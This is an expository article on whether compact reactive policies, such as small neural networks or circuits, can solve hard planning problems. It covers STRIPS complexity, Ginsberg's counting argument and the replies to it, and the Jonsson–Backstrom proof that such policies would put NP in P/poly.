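# Complexity limits on compact reactive policies for hard planning problems

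## What is a compact reactive policy, and when is planning hard?

Planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. A reactive policy is instead a function that takes the current state and returns the next action, with no memory of earlier states. For example, a neural network can map the full current state to an action in one pass. The question is whether such a network, at a feasible size, can handle planning tasks that are hard in the sense of complexity theory, or whether it must do something more, such as generate and compare possible futures before it acts. If reacting is not enough, that would be a reason to expect capable networks to search internally.

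The older planning literature calls a reactive policy a "universal plan" or a "reactive plan". *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* describes it as a representation of many plans at once, one for each state from which the goal can be reached. The paper reports that, in general, a reactive plan cannot be compact, efficient and correct at the same time. This result depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about complexity classes. How much it rules out depends on how one measures policy size and the difficulty of planning problems.

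### States, actions and a small example

The usual notation for planning problems is named after STRIPS, a 1971 planning program. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) defines a planning instance as a finite set of atoms (facts that are each true or false), a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. The atoms and actions alone form the planning structure. A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the atoms that must be true or false beforehand, and effects, which are the atoms it adds to the state or deletes from it. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, taking the action removes the deleted atoms, del(*a*), and then inserts the added ones, add(*a*), so the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into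 one where the goal holds.

Suppose a robot is outside a locked room. Three atoms describe the state: *key* (the robot holds the key), *open* (the door is open) and *inside* (the robot is in the room). The robot has three actions.

- *Take* requires that *key* and *inside* are false, and adds *key*.
- *Unlock* requires that *key* is true and *open* is false. It adds *open* and deletes *key*, because the key stays in the lock.
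- *Enter* requires that *open* is true and *inside* is false, and adds *inside*.

The goal is for *key* and *inside* both to be true. Starting with all three atoms false, the robot reaches the goal if it takes the key, unlocks the door, takes the key back out of the lock, and enters. If it enters right after unlocking the door, it is in the room without the key, and no action applies.

Three atoms give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and a reactive policy for this goal is a table with eight rows:

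| Atoms that are true | Next action |
|---|---|
| none | take |
| key | unlock |
| open | take |
| key, open | enter |
| inside | none (dead end) |
| open, inside | none (dead end) |
| key, inside | none (goal holds) |
| key, open, inside | none (goal holds) |

Each additional atom doubles the size of the table, so *n* atoms give 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten atoms and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many of these states may never occur. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot arm restacks blocks on a table, Bylander's encoding of *b* blocks uses *b*² + *b* atoms and *b*³ − *b*² actions. Three blocks need 12 atoms and 18 actions. The 12 atoms allow 4,096 sets of atoms, but only 13 describe a possible arrangement of the blocks. The number of possible arrangements still grows quickly with the number of blocks. *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*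 (Rintanen, 2016) gives a count of 4,596,553 for nine blocks.

### Policies as circuits

Repeatedly applying a policy and updating the state produces a run, or rollout. A policy is complete if its rollout reaches the goal from every state where the goal is reachable. This definition excludes dead ends, since no policy can reach the goal from them. The table above is a complete policy.

A table is a wasteful way to store a policy. The robot's eight rows reduce to a short rule: without the key, the robot takes it; with the key and a closed door, it unlocks the door; with the key and an open door, it enters. The standard way to measure how short such a rule can be is with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of gates. Input gates carry the input bits, and every other gate computes AND, OR or NOT of earlier gates. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the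 longest path through it. The robot's rule needs two input gates (*key* and *open*), two NOT gates and two AND gates, so a circuit of size six replaces the table. The circuit can ignore the atom *inside* because in every state where it is true, the run has already succeeded or permanently failed.

Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* uses a slightly stricter definition of a policy. Every action the policy returns must be applicable in the current state, and it must return one special symbol when the goal holds and another when it cannot handle the state. A few extra gates would let the policies defined here return both symbols.

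Circuits matter for neural networks because a network running on real hardware is, up to a modest factor in size, a circuit. A computer stores each weight and activation as a string of, say, 16 or 32 bits. Multiplying or adding two such numbers takes a fixed number of gates, and so does applying an activation function with a fixed number of polynomial pieces. A network with *N* nodes and *L* connections performs about one multiplication and one addition per connection and one activation per node, so the total number of gates is proportional to *N* + *L*. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, prove this bound for a fixed number format, for networks with loops as well as feedforward ones. They translate a network into a system of Boolean update rules, which converts to circuits and back with only a linear change in size. If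 the precision increases, the size of the system grows with at most the fourth power of the number of digits, for a fixed base. Conversely, a system of Boolean rules of size *s* can be translated into a network with a number of nodes proportional to *s*.

So if no small circuit computes a policy, no small network does either, regardless of how it is trained or on what data. The same counting applies to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply activations together, which Ahvonen and colleagues' network model does not include, but those multiplications are still arithmetic on fixed-length numbers.

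### Why families and not single networks

A single network has a fixed number of inputs, *n*, and no problem with a fixed number of inputs is hard in the sense of complexity theory, because a table of 2ⁿ rows has constant size, however large. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) shows that if the atoms are plain true/false facts and the actions are fixed in advance, deciding whether a plan exists takes constant time. There are only finitely many initial states and goals, so all the answers can be stored in a table.

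Hardness appears only as problems grow, so theorists consider a family of policies, one for each planning structure in an infinite series of increasingly large ones, and ask how fast the policies must grow. The policies in a family need not resemble one another. Here, a policy is compact if it belongs to a family whose size and evaluation time grow at most polynomially with the size of the planning structure, that is, no faster than some fixed power of it. For circuits, a bound on size is enough, because evaluation time is proportional to size.

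This makes the theory harder to apply. A family whose policies grow like *n*⁵⁰ counts as compact, though nobody could build them, and a proof that no compact family exists does not establish the *n* at which a particular network starts to fail.

### The complexity classes

Complexity classes sort yes/no questions by the resources an algorithm needs in the worst case, as the input grows. For planning, the basic question is whether an instance has a plan.

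P is the class of questions that an ordinary algorithm answers in polynomial time. It includes planning in which no action has preconditions. Bylander's method for this case works backwards from the goals. It repeatedly picks an action that undoes none of the remaining goals and strikes out the goals that action achieves. It stops when the remaining goals already hold in the initial state or no suitable action is left.

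NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding the proof may take far longer. Planning without delete effects is in NP. An atom that becomes true stays true, so no plan needs more steps than there are atoms. The plan itself serves as the proof, because running it shows whether the goal holds.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Unrestricted planning is in PSPACE, even though its plans may be exponentially long. With *n* atoms, a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer plan would visit some state twice and removing the loop would shorten it. To test whether a plan of that length leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every possible halfway state and apply the same test to each half recursively. Only about *n* of these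 tests are open at any time, and each stores a few *n*-bit states, so memory on the order of *n*² is enough, although the running time is enormous.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for that class. A fast method for any complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

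The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE, and its levels are defined by how many times "there exists" and "for all" alternate. NP, with a single "there exists", is the first level. Problems at the second level, written Σ₂, have the form "is there an *x* such that for every *y* some easily checked condition holds?" *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) gives an example from planning. In Stackelberg planning, a leader acts first and tries to make things as costly as possible for a follower, who then plans from the resulting state. Researchers have used it to model attack and defence in computer security. The problem is to decide whether the leader has a plan after which every follower plan within a given cost limit fails. If all plans have polynomial length, this is complete for Σ₂, one level above the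 corresponding problem with a single planner. If NP equalled Σ₂, every higher level would equal NP too. Most researchers think this collapse does not happen, and the case against compact policies depends on that assumption.

Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ, not even P and PSPACE, so "hard" below always means hard unless some widely believed conjecture is false.

### Bylander's map of planning

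Bylander found that STRIPS planning becomes easy only under severe restrictions. In general, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. He proved hardness by encoding an arbitrary Turing machine with polynomial memory as a planning instance. Atoms record the symbol in each memory cell, the position of the read/write head and the machine's internal state, and a few actions reproduce each step of the machine. Each action needs at most two preconditions and two effects, so the problem remains PSPACE-complete even when actions are limited to that size.

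Removing delete effects lowers the problem's complexity to NP-complete. It is still hard because it can encode propositional satisfiability. Actions set each variable to true or to false but never both, further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its literals holds, and the goal is to have every clause marked. The table lists these cases and some easier ones, along with the complexity of deciding whether a plan of at most *k* actions exists.

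| Restriction on the instance | Does any plan exist? | Does a plan of at most *k* actions exist? |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, all positive, and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No delete effects | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions only, one effect per action | polynomial | NP-complete |
| No preconditions | polynomial | NP-complete |
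| At most one precondition per action, fixed number of goals | polynomial | polynomial |

These labels describe the worst case, so a PSPACE-complete language can still contain many easy instances. They are also coarse. In a separate paper on methods of complexity analysis, Bäckström and Jonsson object that very simple planning languages and many far more powerful ones are all PSPACE-complete, so the label does little to distinguish them.

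### Any plan and a shortest plan

The two right-hand columns of the table differ in the middle rows, and the blocks world shows why. Finding some plan is easy, because one can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With a small change of encoding, this problem falls under the row with positive preconditions and one effect per action. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which Bylander credits to earlier work by Gupta and Nau and by Chenoweth. Finding a shortest solution is also NP-hard for the *n* × *n* version of the 8-puzzle, the sliding-tile game.

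Finding the length of a shortest plan can be easier than producing the plan. Erol and colleagues cite the Towers of Hanoi, where a short calculation gives the minimum number of moves, but writing them out takes exponential time because there are exponentially many.

A reactive policy that calls a planner in each state and takes the first action of the returned plan may never reach the goal, even if every plan is correct. Jonsson and Backstrom show this with two atoms, *p* and *q*. The goal is *p*, and one action achieves it directly from any state where *p* is false. Two other actions switch *q* on and off. If *q* is true, the planner returns "switch *q* off, then achieve *p*"; if *q* is false, it returns "switch *q* on, then achieve *p*". Both plans are correct, but the policy takes only the first step of each, so it toggles *q* forever. Shortest plans avoid this problem because every first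 step brings the goal one step nearer, but they are often harder to find. A fast planner for a domain therefore does not guarantee a complete policy for it.

Choosing one action at a time does not make planning easier in general either, although Rintanen notes that people sometimes believe it does. He points out that a complete plan with given properties exists exactly when one can choose a next action with the same properties, so most complexity results apply to both. His comparison concerns a planner that receives the problem before working out what to do. A trained policy is prepared in advance for one planning structure and one goal. Training may take a vast amount of computation, but the resulting policy must be small and fast. Complexity theorists model unlimited preparation of this kind as "advice", and the theorem against compact policies must hold even for policies prepared this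 way.

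## Does counting show that most policies are too large?

The question of how large a reactive policy must be arose from a dispute about robots. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner could work out a robot's reactions automatically and in advance. Until then, programmers had written them by hand. His planner received a goal but no starting state, so it could not plan for a single course of events and had to produce a suitable reaction for every anticipated situation. He called the result a universal plan and presented it as compact.

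*Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, a later patent by Schoppers, describes the kind of problem he had in mind. A robot arm must build a tower of three blocks, A on B on C, on a table where a baby is playing. The baby flattens towers, grabs blocks from the robot's hand and throws them at it. The robot may not touch the baby, snatch blocks back or keep anything out of the baby's reach. Nobody can predict what the baby will do, so a fixed sequence of actions is useless.

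The patented method builds a tree backwards from the goal. The arm puts A on B by lowering its hand, which works only if B is clear, the hand holds A, and the hand is over B. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal with its own action and conditions. A branch ends where the conditions must already hold, given that all the goals above them are unmet. Separate rules order the subgoals. For example, B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because the gripper lifts only one block at a time. When the robot runs the plan, it senses the table and follows the tree down from the goal until it reaches conditions that hold. It takes the action there and starts again, so if the baby knocks over the tower, the next pass ends at a different branch.

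The tree for three blocks is small. Whether such trees stay small in richer settings is another matter.

### Ginsberg's count

Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, argued in "Universal Planning" (*AI Magazine*, 1989) that most universal plans are too large to be practical. He allowed a universal plan to name only primitive actions, which the robot can carry out at once. Without that condition, a table with "think about what to do next" in every row would count as a universal plan. He set aside the work of preparing the plan and considered only how much space it would take up.

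Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1, and *a* actuators that are each on or off. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2ⁿ situations, and in each the policy can choose any of 2ᵃ combinations of actuators. The number of possible policies is therefore

(2^a)^(2^n).

Now count the circuits with *g* gates, where each gate has two inputs and one output. Two inputs have four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. Each of the 2*g* gate inputs, and each of the *a* actuators, takes its signal from one of *g* + *n* places: a gate or a sensor. The number of circuits is therefore at most

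16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

A circuit computes only one policy. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than policies, some policies need larger circuits. With a single actuator, taking logarithms to base 2 shows that *g* gates can cover all the policies only if

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n.

The left side grows only slightly faster than *g*, so *g* has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Solving for *g* gives these values:

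| Sensors (*n*) | Situations | Gates needed to cover all policies, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1.0 × 10⁶ | about 31,000 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6.7 × 10²⁷ |

The mathematics was not new. Claude Shannon had studied the size of switching circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). In their lecture notes, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) credit him with the theorem that most functions of *n* bits need about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, and they cite a 1965 result by Lupanov that no function needs much more. Ginsberg's bound is about half as large because he counts each circuit once for every way of numbering its gates.

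The exceptions are extremely rare. A bound in the University of Washington's *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* implies that fewer than one in 10^78,000 functions of 20 inputs has a circuit of at most 13,107 gates.

Ginsberg also considered whether a rougher policy would be smaller, for example one that moves the robot 1.5 inches where the exact policy moves it 1.6. He argued that merging actions does not help. Even if all the actions are merged into one, so that the circuit only decides whether to act, *a* is 1 and the table above still applies.

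### Useful policies are not random functions

The count describes a policy drawn at random from all possible policies. Ginsberg accepted that the useful ones might be exceptions, but he thought Schoppers needed to argue for this, and he gave examples that suggested the opposite. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Another was chess, where moving one piece by a single square can change which move is best. The baby example was also harder than it looked, because if the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a sensible agent might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is.

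These examples show that a good action can depend on many details at once, but not that the policy is large. A policy with *n* sensors that acts exactly when an odd number of them read 1 needs only *n* − 1 gates, even though changing any one reading changes the decision.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, made a more general objection in the same issue of the magazine. David Chapman had co-designed Pengi, a program that Ginsberg had also criticized. He pointed out that the proof applies to arbitrary functions, not just those that map sensor readings to actions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because it would take a circuit exponential in the number of pixels, and business data processing would be impossible too. Both are feasible because the functions involved have structure. Many inputs never occur, and a program can sort the rest into a few kinds with little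 computation.

Ginsberg had seen a version of this problem. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so he asked whether his argument made planning impossible too. He thought not, because people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and a machine might imitate them. He conceded that this relied on the environment behaving predictably, but a predictable environment could make reactive policies small for the same reason. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a program that plans at run time over one that reacts.

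### Fewer situations and rules with variables

The assumption that every combination of readings can occur is false even in the blocks world, where few combinations of atoms describe a possible arrangement of the blocks. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) redid the estimate using *w*, the number of situations that can occur. Average policy size then grows in proportion to *w*/log *w*.

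This is still large, because *w* grows quickly. For nine blocks, Rintanen's figure of 4,596,553 arrangements gives about 200,000, ignoring constant factors. Schoppers found that his universal plans for *N* blocks grew only like *N*³, which is 729 for nine blocks. He attributed the difference to variables, which let a single rule such as "if some block is on top of B, move it to the table" replace a separate rule for each block that might be there.

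He also derived a general formula for the saving. Let *p* be the number of preconditions per action, *v* the number of those that introduce a new variable, and *b* the number of objects each variable can stand for. The expected size is proportional to *w*/log *w* raised to the power

1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Picturing the plan as a tree helps explain the exponent. Without variables, each of the *v* preconditions needs *b* branches, so every action leads to *p* + (*b* − 1)*v* branches. With variables, it leads to only *p*. If *p* is 3, *v* is 1 and *b* is 9, the exponent is about 0.46, and the estimate falls from 200,000 to about 270. Without variables, the exponent is 1 and the estimate stays at 200,000.

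The formula describes averages, so it cannot guarantee a small plan for any particular problem. Jonsson and Backstrom later noted that their own theorem against compact policies also covers policies with variables.

### Blockhead

Chapman answered the fruitcake example with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It solves a more general task, copying any stack of lettered blocks, and he demonstrated it on 45 blocks. These have 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ configurations, and he reported that Blockhead acts correctly in every one. Its central part is a circuit of 152 gates. By Ginsberg's count, a typical policy for that many situations would need more than 10⁵³ gates.

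The central circuit receives only partial information about the scene, through a visual system with a handful of markers, which are pointers to places in the image. For each marker, the visual system reports whether it is over a block, the table or empty space, and which letter the block carries. The circuit can move a marker by a set distance, to the next object in some direction, or onto another marker. It can also have the visual system find a block with a given letter.

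To copy a stack, Blockhead first uses one marker to find the bottom block of the model. It reads the letter and puts a second marker on another block with the same letter. A third marker climbs to the top of any blocks piled on that one, and Blockhead moves them to the table one at a time. It then adds the uncovered block to the copy, whose top has its own marker, and moves the first marker up to the next letter. Blockhead stops when that marker reaches empty space. Its actions do not depend on which blocks were in the pile or how the rest of the table is arranged, so it can ignore most differences between the 10⁵⁶ configurations.

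However, the 152 gates do not include the visual system that finds the blocks. In Chapman's version, this system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulated world's data. Ginsberg had already made a similar complaint about another solution to the fruitcake problem, a small universal plan by Nils Nilsson that used special sensors to report how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first. If the size of the sensors does not count, a policy can be as small as one likes, because a sensor could report the correct action.

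Blockhead is also not a reactive policy in the sense used here. Its markers keep their positions between steps, which gives it a memory, so it can respond differently to the same arrangement of blocks. Chapman treated this memory as a second reason why Ginsberg's proof did not apply to his programs. He also objected when people called Pengi reactive.

A policy can spell "fruitcake" without memory, though. It can find the longest correct stack that starts with *e* on the table and clear away anything on top of it. It can then move any blocks above the next letter to the table and add that letter to the stack. Each step depends only on the current arrangement, and the size of a circuit for the rule grows polynomially with the number of blocks. Ginsberg's illustration of his count therefore has a compact policy, even if all the sensing is included.

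Chapman wrote that many tasks require making and using plans, and that Pengi's design was good at getting around in the world but not at solving problems.

### Covering every situation or only the likely ones

Schoppers's own reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), described a universal plan as a cache, a store of reactions worked out earlier for whole classes of situations. A cache uses more space to save time. Schoppers accused Ginsberg of arguing from one extreme, computing everything on the spot, against the other, storing everything. He disliked both extremes but defended using more space.

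Schoppers's doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), fits this description. He explains that the program that runs a universal plan can usually find something to do before any planning, though it has to search and may choose badly or too late. The planner then adds rules that let the program act without searching and help it avoid mistakes.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) began with a distinction he thought all three of them accepted. Some researchers worked on pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, while others worked on plans that specify actions only in some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He aimed his count at the pure kind. In the original article, he had written that he would not argue against planning ahead for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or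 even the "vaguely likely ones". He also thought that reactive policies with occasional errors were reasonable for tasks such as walking or playing a video game.

Finally, he objected that a cache does not help in situations it does not cover, where the agent must either make a new plan or accept the limits its designers built in. He considered efficient storage of plans a minor problem by comparison. By his account, Schoppers's decision trees cut the time to find a stored reaction by about 30 percent, but deciding what to do when no stored reaction applied probably took most of the effort.

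This narrowed the disagreement considerably. A complete policy must cover even very unlikely states. Neither Schoppers's defence of caches nor Ginsberg's concession requires such full coverage, and a robot that meets only familiar situations may not need it either.

### From most policies to a particular problem

Even for complete policies, the count does not apply well to planning problems, because they have short descriptions, which limits how many there can be. An action's preconditions can require an atom to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and its effects can add the atom, delete it or leave it alone. This gives nine options per atom and action, so with 20 atoms and 100 actions there are at most 9^2000 planning structures. A goal can also require each atom to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so each structure has at most 3^20 goals. In total there are fewer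 than 2^6372 problems, compared with 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to a single bit.

If we choose one complete policy for each of these problems, Ginsberg's method can show that some of the chosen policies are large only if the policies outnumber the small circuits. But his upper limit on the number of circuits passes 2^6372 at about 310 gates, even with one actuator. The method could therefore never prove that any planning problem of this size needs more than about 310 gates, although some may need far more.

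Proving that a particular problem needs large circuits means ruling out every small circuit for it, including ones nobody has thought of. In the lecture slides *Circuit Lower Bounds*, Umans notes that researchers believe some problems in NP need circuits of exponential size, but gives 4.5*n* gates as the best lower bound proved at the time. For 100 inputs that is 450 gates, while the counting argument gives 6.7 × 10²⁷ for a typical function. Later improved bounds are also linear in *n*.

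Jonsson and Backstrom concluded that the 1989 exchange did not settle the question with a formal proof. They proved that a specific family of planning problems has no compact complete policies, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

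## Why would small policies for every instance collapse complexity classes?

The proof by Jonsson and Backstrom turns a reactive policy into a solver for 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT instance is a formula made of clauses such as (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. The proof encodes formulas as initial states of a planning problem so that one policy handles all formulas with the same number of variables. If the policy is small and fast, so is the solver. A theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton shows that small, fast solvers for 3SAT would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

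The solver contains a policy, and the proof assumes nothing about where that policy came from, so the solver is not an ordinary algorithm. Describing it requires a model of computation in which part of the program is supplied in advance.

### Advice

P/poly is the class of yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time when it receives, along with the input, an advice string of polynomial length. The advice can depend only on the input's length, so all inputs of the same length share one advice string.

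The same class contains exactly the questions that polynomial-size circuits can answer. Bun (2023) proves both directions in *Lecture Notes 13*. To turn a family of circuits into an algorithm with advice, let the advice for length *n* describe the circuit with *n* inputs, which the algorithm then simulates. To turn an algorithm with advice into circuits, convert its run on inputs of length *n* into a circuit and build in the advice string as constants.

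Advice and the proofs that define NP are both helpful strings that the algorithm does not have to find. In NP, each "yes" input has its own proof, which the algorithm can check. A single advice string must work for all inputs of its length, so "there exists" comes before "for all" instead of after it. The algorithm relies on the advice for both "yes" and "no" answers.

Advice does not have to be computable. One example is the problem of deciding, given a string of *n* ones, whether program *n* in a numbered list of all computer programs ever halts. No algorithm can do this for every *n*, but one bit of advice for each input length gives the answer. So P/poly contains problems that no computer can solve without advice.

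Advice can therefore represent a policy produced by any kind of preparation, including gradient descent, an engineer's work, or a process that no computer could carry out. If no advice of polynomial length is good enough, no training method can produce an adequate compact policy. Jonsson and Backstrom emphasize that their result covers every mechanism of polynomial size that runs in polynomial time.

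### One planning structure for all formulas

A policy belongs to one planning structure and one goal. Jonsson and Backstrom put every possible clause into the structure and use the initial state to select the clauses of a particular formula, so that different formulas can share a policy. If the structure contained actions only for the clauses of one formula, each formula would need its own policy, and a separate string for each formula does not count as advice.

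With *n* variables there are 2*n* literals (a variable or its negation), so there are at most (2*n*)³ = 8*n*³ clauses of three literals. The structure has three kinds of atom:

- T(*i*) is true if the plan has set variable xᵢ to true.
- F(*i*) is true if the plan has set xᵢ to false.
- C(*j*) is true if clause *j* needs no more work, either because the formula does not contain it or because the plan has marked it as satisfied.

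The actions are:

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Must be false beforehand | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set xᵢ true | | T(*i*), F(*i*) | T(*i*) |
| Set xᵢ false | | T(*i*), F(*i*) | F(*i*) |
| Mark clause *j*, if it contains xᵢ | T(*i*) | C(*j*) | C(*j*) |
| Mark clause *j*, if it contains "not xᵢ" | F(*i*) | C(*j*) | C(*j*) |

The goal is for every C(*j*) to be true. In the initial state for a particular formula, all the T and F atoms are false, and C(*j*) is true for exactly the clauses that the formula does not contain. The atoms, actions and goal are therefore the same for all formulas with *n* variables. Only the initial state changes, and a policy takes the state as its input.

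The goal is reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a plan can set the variables to match it and then mark each clause using one of its true literals. In the other direction, a plan can mark a clause only after making one of its literals true, and it can never set a variable both ways. A plan that reaches the goal therefore gives a satisfying assignment, in which any unset variables can take either value.

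No plan has more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps, because there are only that many atoms, every action adds one that was false beforehand, and no action deletes any. This limit applies to any sequence of actions, so even a bad policy must stop within that many steps.

In these very restricted planning problems, no action has delete effects, more than two preconditions or more than one effect. The difficulty comes from the negative preconditions that prevent a plan from setting a variable both ways. Without them, a plan could make T(*i*) and F(*i*) true for every variable and then mark every clause. The problem would then fall under one of Bylander's easy cases, with only positive preconditions and one effect per action.

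### A formula with a fatal move

For three variables, the count 8*n*³ gives 216 clauses, including clauses that repeat a variable and clauses that differ only in the order of their literals. The eight clauses that contain each variable once, one for each pattern of signs, are enough for an example. The structure then has 14 atoms and 30 actions, and it covers 2⁸ = 256 formulas.

Consider the formula made up of the four clauses that contain "not x₁":

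- (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)
- (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)
- (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)
- (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

In the initial state, the C atoms of the other four clauses are true and the remaining ten atoms are false. The policy can set x₁ to false and then mark all four clauses using "not x₁", which takes five steps.

If it sets x₁ to true, the goal becomes unreachable. The literal "not x₁" can no longer satisfy anything, so x₂ and x₃ have to satisfy all four clauses on their own. Whatever their values, one clause is left over:

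| x₂ | x₃ | Clause that the plan cannot mark |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃) |
| true | false | (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) |
| false | true | (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) |
| false | false | (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) |

The mistake is permanent, because no action removes T(1) and the action that sets x₁ to false requires T(1) to be false.

For the formula with the other four clauses, which contain x₁ without "not", setting x₁ to true works and setting it to false is fatal. The same policy has to handle both formulas, and it can tell them apart only by the C atoms. This is easy with three variables, but with hundreds, a fatal choice may show up only after many more choices, and nobody knows a method that quickly recognizes such choices in every formula.

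### From a policy to a solver

Suppose that for every *n* this structure has a complete policy, and that one fixed polynomial limits the size and evaluation time of all these policies. Then the following algorithm decides whether a formula with *n* variables is satisfiable:

1. Write down the initial state that encodes the formula.
2. Give the current state to the policy, apply the action it returns, and repeat.
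3. Stop when the goal holds, when the policy returns no applicable action, or after 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the goal holds and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

A "satisfiable" answer is correct because only a satisfying assignment leads to the goal. An "unsatisfiable" answer is correct because a complete policy reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The algorithm runs in polynomial time because it evaluates a fast policy a polynomial number of times. For 100 variables, it needs at most 8,000,200 evaluations.

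The policy serves as the algorithm's advice. To make this exact, one can encode a formula with *n* variables as a string of 8*n*³ bits, one for each possible clause. All formulas with *n* variables then have the same length, so a description of the policy depends only on the length of the input. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* uses an encoding of this kind. The encoding allows a formula to list variables that appear in none of its clauses, which does not affect the argument.

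So 3SAT is in P/poly. Every other problem in NP translates into 3SAT in polynomial time. Inputs of the same length may produce formulas with different numbers of variables, but adding unused variables makes the numbers match. Therefore, if these policies exist, all of NP is in P/poly.

*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) restated the theorem for classes of planning structures. In this version, no polynomial limits both the size and the running time of complete policies for all planning structures and goals, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The theorem needs both limits, because complete policies always exist if either is dropped. It applies to policies that may follow any plan, unlike a similar theorem that Bart Selman had proved earlier for policies that must follow shortest plans in the blocks world.

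The converse also holds for the 3SAT structures. Plans are short, so deciding whether the goal is reachable from a given state is in NP. If NP is in P/poly, small circuits can decide it, and a policy can check the applicable actions and take the first that leaves the goal reachable. Each action uses up an atom, so the policy cannot run forever and must reach the goal. Compact complete policies for these structures therefore exist if and only if NP is in P/poly. This means that no proof can rule them out from an assumption weaker than NP not being in P/poly.

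### Memory and randomness

The proof also holds for policies that carry a polynomial amount of memory from one step to the next, because the solver can carry that memory too and the rollout still takes polynomial time. The theorem would therefore still apply to a policy that used markers, as Chapman's Blockhead does.

Randomness does not help either, which matters because many trained networks sample their actions. Suppose a policy tosses coins and reaches the goal with probability at least 1/2 for every satisfiable formula. Run it 8*n*³ + 1 times with new coin tosses each time. For a given satisfiable formula, the probability that every run fails is at most

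(1/2)^(8n³ + 1).

There are at most 2^(8n³) formulas, so the runs fail for at least one satisfiable formula with probability at most 1/2. Some fixed list of coin tosses must therefore work for all satisfiable formulas. That list has polynomial length, so it can be part of the advice. Jonsson and colleagues likewise conclude that random bits do not make efficient policies possible for planning in general, although they find a restricted class where random bits do help.

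### When the first action gives the answer away

In the structure described above, the solver needs a whole rollout to get its answer. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* gives another encoding of 3SAT in which one action is enough. Every plan must start by committing to show either that the formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable. To show that it is satisfiable, the plan sets the variables and checks the clauses one at a time. To show that it is unsatisfiable, the plan counts through all 2ⁿ assignments and identifies a clause that each one makes false.

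The commitment is irreversible, and only the correct one leads to the goal. Every formula therefore has a plan, whose first action shows whether the formula is satisfiable. The plan for an unsatisfiable formula has more than 2ⁿ steps, but a solver can stop after the first.

The paper uses this encoding to show that P would equal NP if a single efficient algorithm could produce the actions of a plan for every solvable instance. The encoding also works for policies, because the structure and goal are the same for all formulas with *n* variables. One evaluation of a compact complete policy would decide satisfiability, so choosing one action can be as hard as solving the whole problem.

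### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Karp and Lipton published their theorem in 1980. According to the lecture notes *Karp-Lipton Theorems*, they first proved that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level if NP is in P/poly, and Michael Sipser improved this to the second level, Σ₂.

Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" in Σ₂ gives the class Π₂, whose questions have the form

for every *x*, is there a *y* such that φ(*x*, *y*) holds?

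Here *x* and *y* are strings of polynomial length and φ is a condition checkable in polynomial time. In Stackelberg planning, one such question is whether the follower still has a plan within the cost bound whatever the leader does. One could prove a "yes" answer by listing a suitable *y* for every *x*, but the list would be exponentially long. The idea behind the theorem is that if NP has small circuits, a small circuit can replace the list.

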